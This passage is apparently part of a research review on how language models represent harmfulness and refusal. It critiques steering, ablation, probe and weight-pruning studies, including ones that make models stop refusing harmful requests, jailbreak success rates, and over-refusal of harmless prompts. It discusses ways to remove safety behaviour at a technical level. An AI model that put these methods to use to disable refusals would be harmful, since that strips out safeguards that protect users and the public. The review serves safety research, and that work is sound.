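| Make a bomb | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | add the refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness results are the best evidence in the paper. Adding the same direction makes a model refuse to explain how to bake a cake and answer "Certainly" when asked whether baking one could cause harm. A direction that only promoted refusal words would have led to "No" on the harm question, and one that only promoted agreement wouldn't have caused the refusal. Both responses make sense if the direction makes the model represent baking a cake as more harmful. The results also count against the simplest artefacts, because adding a direction that captured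 only a full stop at the end of the prompt should not make a cake seem dangerous.

The evidence on refusal is less clear. After steering along the refusal direction, the models generally kept answering "No" to harmless requests, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judgement of harm had not changed. But the direction could have made the cake seem more harmful while also promoting the word "No", so that the two effects cancelled out. With the bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which would literally mean that making a bomb is harmless. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret this "No" as a refusal that the direction triggers directly. That is more plausible, but it means that the answer no longer shows whether the model judges the request to be harmful.

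Neutral labels would avoid this overlap. The model could answer "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, with the letters swapped in half the trials, so that neither answer would also serve as a refusal. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be another check. The next section describes a steering result that failed under a stricter control.

### Whether "No" is a refusal

A commenter, jamies, raised a related objection on Zhao and colleagues' post about the work. The figure for this task plots a "refusal rate", which elsewhere in the work is the share of replies with stock phrases such as "Sorry" but here seemed to be the share of "No" answers. The commenter argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question, so if steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it has not caused refusal. This perhaps undermines the claim that the direction controls refusal,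 though the commenter added that it did not affect the main purpose of the experiment.

Zhao confirmed that the plotted rate was the share of "No" answers. Zhao said that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which may be shallow in that it elicits words that express refusal, and the context determines whether those words decline a request or answer a question. Zhao left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all or only produce such words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao said that the outputs could be mixed, with the steered model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes answering with something like "No".

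In an ordinary chat, refusal words nearly always come with an actual refusal, so a direction for the words and a direction for the decision to decline would give the same scores. The reply-inversion task separates the two, and the refusal direction seems to follow the words. The "refusal" that Zhao and colleagues distinguish from harmfulness is therefore closer to a way of starting a reply than to the refusal tendency defined at the beginning. The claim about harmfulness doesn't depend on this.

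### Fine-tuning and detection

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' responses but left their internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A measure of the tendency to refuse should have fallen, so the signal at the instruction token isn't simply such a measure. It could still reflect a lasting effect of the models' earlier safety training.

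The project page also says that this fine-tuning had minimal impact on the models' underlying "beliefs" about refusal, meaning the scores from the post-instruction token. The paper's abstract makes the claim only for harmfulness. If it also holds for refusal, the post-instruction token kept signalling refusal in models that no longer refused. The token was called a refusal signal because it matched the models' behaviour, and after fine-tuning it would no longer do so.

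Zhao and colleagues also use the harmfulness signal as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It classifies a request by which cluster its activation is closer to, so it needs no separate classifier model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned for this purpose, on jailbreaks that had succeeded and on the two kinds of exception. The largest gap they highlight is for persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, where Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. Those prompts are all harmful, so a detector could score well on them by flagging nearly everything. Latent Guard also did well on over-refused harmless requests, which makes this explanation less likely.

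A detector that had only learned to predict refusal would fail on these test cases, so the result is useful evidence for validity. Newer detectors use activations from more of the network. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, uses linear probes to find safety-related neurons in many layers and combines them with a weight for each layer. Developers can judge such tools by their error rates without settling what the underlying signal represents.

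### Both directions across layers and during the reply

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed the two directions through all the layers and into the text the model writes. It used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat. Because the two sets come from different collections, differences in style could also separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

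In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation depends on the layer. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 of 32, where Chua and colleagues describe the two as tightly coupled, and is lowest from about layer 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine instead stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at the last layer. A single figure, such as the 0.1 for Llama 2, therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured. Chua and colleagues also tested three more models, from the Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, and found that the separation in the prompt varies by family.

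For the reply, they averaged the activations over its first 32 tokens and computed two more directions:

$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Each $\bar{h}$ is an average over replies of one kind: harmful, benign or refusing. This gives two traits, each measured at two places, which is close to the layout of a Campbell-Fiske matrix, though with cosines in place of correlations. In Qwen, the results go against a clean separation:

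| Cosine in Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In both layers, the harmfulness direction in the reply is more similar to the refusal direction in the reply than to the harmfulness direction in the prompt. The third of the 1959 criteria is meant to detect this pattern. The results look better for Llama, whose cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal in the reply falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, where the directions for the same concept stay aligned between prompt and reply.

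Chua and colleagues conclude that the separation between harmfulness and refusal in the reply replicates in all five model families. But they compared the families at one layer each, which they chose using a score that is highest where harmfulness and refusal are far apart and each concept matches itself across positions. Searching some 20 or more layers for the best example of a pattern tends to find one, so the agreement among families is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

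The formulas also imply that when the cosine between $v_{\text{harm}}$ and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is positive, the average refusal lies further along $v_{\text{harm}}$ than the average harmful reply. In both Llama and Qwen, refusals therefore score on average as more harmful than harmful replies. One explanation is that refusals mention harm, often in the first sentence, while a harmful answer may begin like any other set of instructions. The direction would then partly measure how much a text is about danger.

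This affects the paper's most striking claim, that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. Chua and colleagues base the claim on three types of successful jailbreak. In Llama, the first type left the prompt's harmfulness score high and its refusal score low, the second lowered harmfulness but raised refusal, and the third lowered both. As the model wrote its answer, harmfulness scores rose to the level of ordinary harmful replies for two of the types, including the second, and to a moderate level for the other. These rises show that the activations respond to what the model is writing. Determining whether they respond to its harmfulness or its subject would require a comparison with harmless replies on the same subjects, such as a history of explosives.

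The jailbreaks that raised the refusal score are also a problem for the refusal direction, because the model answered those prompts despite a high score at the post-instruction token. In these results, harmfulness and refusal scores can each be high while the other is low, but in one of those two cases the refusal score does not match whether the model refused.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to bring the two signals together. On a harmful prompt, the training penalises the model if either score falls below a margin $m$:

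$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Each score $p$ is the cosine between the model's activation and the corresponding direction. On harmless prompts, the training penalises any positive score. Similar loss terms apply to the reply, and others reward explicit refusals of harmful prompts and keep answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The baseline below is ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

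| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models more willing to refuse in general. HARC made them less likely both to refuse harmless prompts and to answer harmful ones, so their refusals followed harm more closely. We would expect this if the original models had information about harm that their refusals did not fully use. This evidence is only suggestive, because HARC includes a term that protects answers to harmless prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, and that term could account for much of the lower over-refusal. HARC also raised the cosine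 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the trained layers and those after them. The angle between the directions therefore depends partly on training, and it may differ between two models because their developers trained them differently.

### Six languages

Kompella and Mahajan's *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) comes closest to measuring harm by several methods, using several languages. They examined Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks. They took 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language.

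At layer 11 of 19, these directions nearly coincide. The average cosine is 0.95 between two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The input language is also hardest to identify from the activations at this layer. A probe identifies it with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. A direction that depended on particular English words or on punctuation would be unlikely to reappear in Tamil, and the matched twins remove many differences of style. But translation preserves the topic of each request, so the shared direction could still partly reflect the topics common in harmful requests.

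Kompella and Mahajan computed their refusal direction as the difference in activations between refused and answered cases, at the point where the model gives its verdict. This avoids a weakness of earlier comparisons, which derived both the harm and refusal directions from harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine between this difference and the harm direction is at most 0.10 at any layer, though it reaches 0.15 for one language at layer 11. The length of the difference also grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, while the harm signal is clearest in the middle layers.

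Refused and answered cases still differ along the harm direction, with the largest gap, 0.95 standard deviations, at layer 9. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a harm score at that layer would predict refusal with an AUROC of about 0.75. The harm direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction but provides a fair amount of information about whether the model refuses, as one would expect if harm were one of several reasons for refusing.

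Kompella and Mahajan tested how the harm direction affects refusal by steering a model with it. Adding the direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the model made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared at the output. When they added it at every step while the model reasoned and wrote its reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). A random direction of the same length had this effect on only about 13%. The steered model refused 4% of harmless requests, so steering mostly affected requests that were already suspicious. Steering along the refusal direction, which is computed from refusals, worked in at most one of five attempts. In this model, the harm direction therefore influences refusal more than the refusal direction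 does.

Sarvam-30B refuses less reliably in Indian languages than in English. Kompella and Mahajan attribute this to the late layers, because the model detects harm along nearly the same direction in every language. The subnetworks most associated with harm overlap considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at layer 18. But detection may contribute more than they allow, because the gap between harmful and harmless averages is 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes are about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. The larger gap in English could come from more English text in pretraining, more safety training in English, or both.

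Most of this evidence comes from one model. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found a similar late mechanism for refusal, but they describe the perpendicular geometry as model-specific. They also caution that models that don't reason before answering may work differently.

### Whether harmfulness is a single trait

A harmfulness direction averaged over weapons, fraud and racial hatred may combine things that a model represents separately. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly reports that subcategories of harm occupy a shared, structured space but don't converge on one direction.

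Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached a more unified result. They trained a probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, using the outputs of the attention components. At almost every layer, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the "energy" of the 55 probes, meaning the sum of their squared lengths. If $n$ probes have equal length and each pair has the same positive cosine $c$, the share of the main direction is

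$$\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}$$

With 55 probes, a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95 between every pair. The probes for racial hatred and employment scams would then be almost identical.

The design makes such agreement likely whatever the model represents. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from one subcategory and ten safe prompts from Alpaca. If every subcategory used the same safe prompts, each probe had to distinguish Alpaca prompts from a set of harmful questions, which it could do by style alone. The drop in accuracy on other datasets supports this suspicion. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out data from the same sources, but only 65% on HarmBench and a set of school mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on the residual stream averaged 60% on this second test.

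Nine of the ten words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe at layer 16 were also among the top ten for the data-theft probe at layer 19, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". When Shah and colleagues sorted the 55 directions into clusters, the clusters matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.0003 (1 would be a perfect match). Any remaining differences among the probes don't seem to reflect kinds of harm.

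Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, and they suggest that each subcategory may have a more complex, nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation is that removing a trained probe's direction, unlike removing the difference in means, eliminates only the part of the gap between the two classes' average activations that lies along that direction. A second linear probe can use the rest, so high accuracy after removal doesn't imply several kinds of harm.

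Ablating the main direction had little effect on refusal. The share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts went from 89% to 91%, and removing the directions of all 55 probes gave the same 91%. If the model relied on these directions to recognise what it should refuse, removing them should have made its responses less safe. Steering along the main direction reduced harmful replies, but strong steering can change behaviour even along a direction that the model hardly uses.

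The variation that Zhao and colleagues found therefore conflicts with few other findings. If harmfulness is not a single trait, the direction a researcher finds depends on the mix of categories in the prompts. Suppose ten categories each have their own direction and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. The average direction then has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them, an angle of about 42°. It would detect all ten fairly well without exactly matching any of them. In a fairer test, researchers would give each category its own matched harmless prompts, train a probe on one category and apply it to the others, separately for requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

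## What the refusal decision takes as its input

A model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately and still refuse because of harmfulness, so a small cosine between the two directions does not show what refusal depends on. It could depend on the model's estimate of harm, a broader judgement of right and wrong, or the role its instructions assign it. Researchers test this by changing one possible input and checking whether refusal changes.

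### Swapping parts of matched requests

Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses interchange patching to test which parts of OLMo-3 7B's activations affect refusal. The method starts from twins, which are similar requests that call for opposite judgements, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's money and a request for help managing that money honestly. While the model processes one request, the researcher replaces part of its activation with the same part from the twin. If this moves the model away from refusing the harmful request, refusal depends on that part.

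The swapped parts were moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson compared activations for morally loaded and neutral texts, such as short stories and everyday statements, and ranked the directions along which they differ most. Each swap covered the top 1, 3, 8 or 16 of them. The effect was measured at the token just before the reply, along two directions. The refusal direction separates requests that the model refuses from those it answers, and the judgement direction separates cases where it is about to approve of something from cases where it is about to disapprove. The transfer is the share of the full effect that a partial swap reproduces:

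$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change after swapping } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change after swapping everything}}$$

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm and not on the wider moral content behind its judgements. Transfer to judgement kept rising as the swap covered more directions, while transfer to refusal levelled off near 0.24. Swapping a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, and swapping random directions gave almost none. The refusal figures combine 42 twins from two runs.

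The difference between the two columns is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper gives a confidence interval for only one such difference, from a closely related comparison. That difference is 0.21, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 twins. The paper relies instead on the refusal interval at 16 directions, which lies well below 0.66. But the paper gives no interval for the 0.66, and the judgement figures come only from pairs common to both runs, so the extra twins didn't make them more precise.

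The paper also reports that about 76% of refusal's input lies outside the 16 moral directions. This is simply 1 − 0.24, so its interval runs from 59% to 87%. It would be easy to assume that the 76% is harm, but results from the first 23 twins show otherwise:

| Part swapped | Change along the refusal direction | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.083 | 100% |
| Three moral directions | −0.028 | 34% |
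| Everything except those three | −0.064 | 76% |
| The harm direction alone | −0.026 | 31% |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | 1% |

The harm direction reproduces about a third of the effect on refusal. The rest may come partly from information about harm that lies along other directions and partly from differences in topic or wording between the twins. The moral directions may also contain something besides harm that affects refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from them, the remainder still had about half of their effect, but the experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small.

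The measured outcome is also a score along a direction, not a refusal. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, which left few refusals to change. On another set of 100 harmful requests, ablating the refusal direction at one layer unexpectedly increased refusals from 62 to 78. The model began refusing 33 requests and stopped refusing 17, while ablating random directions changed none of its decisions. Editing a refusal direction out of the weights did stop this model from refusing, but a shift in the score is still an uncertain guide to what the model would do.

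The same test offers some evidence that refusal and moral judgement are not cleanly separate. Ablating the judgement direction raised refusals from 62 to 74, and all 12 changes were from answering to refusing. Ablating the refusal direction had no detectable effect on the accuracy of moral judgements. Moral judgement may therefore influence refusal without refusal influencing moral judgement. However, Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the judgement direction simply lies close to something that controls refusal.

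### Chance levels at the decision token

The token just before the reply is a poor place to look for small cosines, because its activations vary in few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis of the activations, then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If 15 axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 15. Reblitz-Richardson found ratios of 14.7 for OLMo-3, 8.6 for Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 for GPT-OSS 20B. At tokens inside the text, the ratio was above 30 in the first three models. The difference makes sense because the chat template puts the same token before every reply, so that token's activation can vary only through what attention brings in from the request.

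Two random directions tend to have a larger cosine when there are fewer dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions but 0.26 for 15. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be remarkable in the full space, but at this token it could easily arise by chance.

| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgement | Level that 95% of random pairs stay below |
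|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

None of the three cosines is evidence that refusal and judgement are related. The low values for OLMo-3 and Llama are what one would expect from two unrelated directions, since about three in ten random pairs of directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson interprets these values as active separation, which seems too strong.

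Reblitz-Richardson checked this kind of geometric test on known moral directions by measuring how much of each one lies within the space of the others. In OLMo-3 at this token, the result was 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions reached 0.56. Since known moral directions can score lower than random ones, the test can't show that refusal lacks moral content. The swapping experiment avoids this problem because it measures effects instead of angles.

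### The same question in four models

Reblitz-Richardson also ran swapping experiments on Llama and Qwen, and repeated the one on OLMo-3 at an earlier layer.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement | Harm direction alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | harm |
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not reported | harm |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | broad moral content |
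| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 | unresolved |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not measured | not measured | not measured | harm, from cosines only |

In Llama, the moral directions account for nearly all of the effect on refusal, considerably more than the harm direction does. Ablation supports this result. Removing the refusal direction from Llama's weights reduced refusals from 90% to 48% and accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. Refusal and moral judgement are therefore not cleanly separable in this model.

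The results depend strongly on the choice of layer. Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 for Llama because swapping out harmful content no longer had a consistent effect on refusal by layer 16, possibly because refusal was already determined by then. At layer 12, the gap between judgement and refusal in OLMo-3 shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10. That is no larger than Qwen's gap of 0.12, which Reblitz-Richardson calls unresolved because its interval, from 19 twins, runs from −0.04 to 0.25. The contrast between OLMo-3 and Llama in transfer to refusal (0.43 and 0.85) is more convincing than the label "harm" for OLMo-3.

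For GPT-OSS, the evidence from directions is only correlational. Its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the harm direction at the end of the request, but the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts there, so they would agree almost automatically. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine is 0.49, compared with 0.13 for moral content unrelated to harm. The reasoning itself is also an input to refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused 7 out of 7. Arguments that harmful requests were legitimate made it answer 6 out of 10, and 5 out of 10 in a repeat. The samples are small, but these tests measured refusals directly.

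In the reply-inversion task from the previous section, a model states whether a request is harmful. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the Llama test, comparing the harm direction with a random direction of the same length. This time the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence from this test therefore comes only from Qwen. Zhao and colleagues found their effect in Llama 3, a closely related model, so their result needs the same control.

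### More than one direction controls refusal

All these experiments measure refusal along one direction per model, although other directions can also control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues find such directions by optimization rather than by averaging activations. They start with a random direction and adjust it until ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it barely changes answers to harmless requests.

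Extending the search to several directions at once produced "cones", sets of perpendicular directions whose positive combinations also control refusal. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Combinations in the larger cones controlled refusal less reliably, especially in small models.

Perpendicular directions need not be independent, however. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating $r$ leaves the score along $v$ unchanged at that point:

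$$v^\top (x - r\,r^\top x) = v^\top x - (v^\top r)(r^\top x) = v^\top x$$

But later layers compute new values from the altered activation. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, which gives (2, 3). If a researcher sets the first number to zero before that layer, the layer outputs (0, 1). The second number is then 1 instead of 3, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

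Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B and other models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer under study. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several nearly independent directions that each affected refusal more than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together made more jailbreaks succeed than ablating the difference in means.

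These directions may have more in common than the test shows, because they were all trained on the same target replies, generated by steering with the usual refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues note that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. Even so, the finding weakens any conclusion drawn from a low transfer score. In OLMo-3, for example, moral content could influence refusal through a direction that Reblitz-Richardson did not measure.

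### Different kinds of refusal

The refusal direction also depends on the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different samples of the same kind had average cosine similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99, while directions for different kinds typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

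The directions could still reflect subject matter rather than the reason for refusing, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. A direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions from two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and directions from three sets of other prompts rewritten to invite safety refusals had small effects. The directions partly reflect the reason for refusing, but this is clear in only one of the six cases.

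The directions had similar effects partly because the steering was strong. At the highest strengths, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything. At a lower strength, a direction derived from requests that treat the model as human made it refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 38% of harmless ones, while the direction for professional advice made it refuse 98% and 82%.

Ablation results were much less uniform and depended heavily on the choice of prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after one direction was ablated. The directions in the first two columns both come from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the WildGuardMix collection.

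| Model | Prompts chosen by the model's own replies | Prompts chosen by the collection's labels | Prompts mixed across all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.5% | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8% | 75.8% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 60.5% | 37.9% |

(The last column averages five random draws. The paper's main summary gives 69.5% to 87.1% for the mixed direction, but its detailed results list those figures under other ways of choosing prompts.)

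Joad and colleagues take the weak effect of most single-kind directions as evidence that refusal has several components. The first two columns give reason to doubt this. Both directions contrast harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection, yet in Gemma one removes three-quarters of refusals and the other almost none. Poor transfer between kinds can't explain the weaker direction's failure, because it also fails on safety refusals, the kind it came from. Much of the variation is what Campbell and Fiske call method variance, which comes from how something is measured rather than from what is being measured.

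### Persona as a further input

A model's instructions can also change whether it refuses the same request. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting system prompts that encourage full answers with ones that encourage evasion. Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced refusals on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B.

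In Llama, most of the refusals lost under steering became degenerate replies, meaning replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and were usually incoherent or off-topic. Zhong and Li classified 56% of the steered replies as degenerate and 42% as harmful. Llama still answered ordinary questions coherently.

Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at different layers of the steered Llama to find out where the persona acts. The refusal rate stayed at 2.6% when the direction was added at layer 14, but rose to 42.8% at layer 22 and to 65.5% at layers 22 and 24 together. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. The layer 14 result is hard to interpret because one safety classifier labeled 98% of the replies unsafe, while two other judges found almost nothing harmful in them, so many may have been broken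 text.

Their main evidence comes from ablating the persona direction again after adding it:

| Layer of ablation | Refusals in Llama |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |

The result at layer 20 is nearly guaranteed, because the ablation removes the direction just added at that layer. Ablation at layer 18 could hardly restore refusals, because the steering comes later. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. They suggest that the added direction takes several layers to produce its effect, but they don't suggest that an unsteered model controls refusal at this depth. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left refusals at 1.6%, so the recovery there is specific to the persona direction.

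It is also unclear how far the direction represents a persona. The evasive system prompts include instructions such as "Always deflect, redirect, or refuse", so the contrast is partly between complying and refusing. Zhong and Li argue that the direction is not simply the refusal direction reversed, because its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. They compare these values with random directions in the full activation space. But both directions come from the last token of the prompt, where Reblitz-Richardson found only about ten effective dimensions in these same models, so the angles are weak evidence of how closely the two are related.

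Zhong and Li didn't test whether steering changed the models' recognition of harm. Steering could reduce refusals because the model no longer recognizes the requests as harmful, or because it takes on a role in which it answers despite recognizing the harm. Asking the steered model to judge whether each request is harmful, using neutral labels as suggested for the reply-inversion task, would help distinguish these explanations.

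## Evidence from removing weights

Every direction in the previous sections depends on a choice of layer, token and contrasting prompts. Removing weights avoids those choices. A weight is one of the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and the same weights process every token of every prompt. If a researcher sets some weights to zero and the model loses one ability but keeps the others, the lost ability depended on those weights. The researcher can then ask the edited model any question, including whether a request is harmful, which the persona experiments did not test.

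In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive weight-removal experiments. They looked for the weights that models need to write harmful answers, and then for the weights they use to refuse, explain harm and detect it.

### How a weight gets its score

Orgad and colleagues start from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which the model itself wrote after they had disabled its refusals. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to such an answer, so a less likely answer has a higher loss. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight $W$ increases. A weight's score is

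$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Setting $W$ to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by about $-I(W)$. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by about $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, which means the weight supports that answer. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues average each weight's scores over 412 answers and pick out the weights with the most negative averages.

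Many of these weights also matter for ordinary language, so each weight gets another score from harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign. If the weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.01 on the harmless answers, it scores only 0.005 and remains a candidate for removal. With a gradient of 0.4 it would score 0.2, and if that put it among the top scores, the researchers would spare it. The weights they remove are the set difference

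$$S(p, q) = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) - S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the fractions of all weights that count as top-ranked on harmful and harmless answers.

The set difference comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which scored refusals instead of harmful answers and ignored the sign in both scores. In Llama 2 chat models, removing less than 3% of the weights ended nearly all refusals of harmful requests. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before the edit in the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the top-ranked weights without sparing any lowered accuracy to about 35%.

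To find the relevant parts of the model, Wei and colleagues also trained a probe on each of its 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within the attention layers) to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the probes were over 95% accurate, but removing the heads with the most accurate probes stopped refusals less effectively than removing weights by score. Being able to read harm from a component therefore doesn't show that refusal depends on it. Refusal may still use this information, though, because Wei and colleagues removed at most 300 heads, which left more than 200 others from which a probe could read harm with over 95% accuracy.

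Scoring weights involves choices too, such as which answers to use, which harmless data to protect and how much to remove. Orgad and colleagues found that scoring worked much better without the chat template, possibly because the template's markers bias the scores towards weights that process the template. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is another source of method variance.

### What happens to harmful answers

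Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In Llama, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights. The weights that ranked highest on harmful answers made up 0.004% of Llama's total, so the sparing rule must have protected at least three-quarters of them. Writing harmful answers and writing ordinary ones evidently rely on many of the same weights, and the experiment concerns those that remain after the shared ones are excluded.

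A classifier scored the models' replies to new harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for willing and specific replies. Harmful answers decreased sharply in all three models, but the size of the decrease depended on the test. On requests from the collection used to choose the weights, Llama's score could fall by up to 97% with a loss of no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. In the hardest test, which used new requests and both removed and bypassed refusals, Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. Repetitive or incoherent text replaced much of the harmful output that disappeared. The edited Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B) in the same test.

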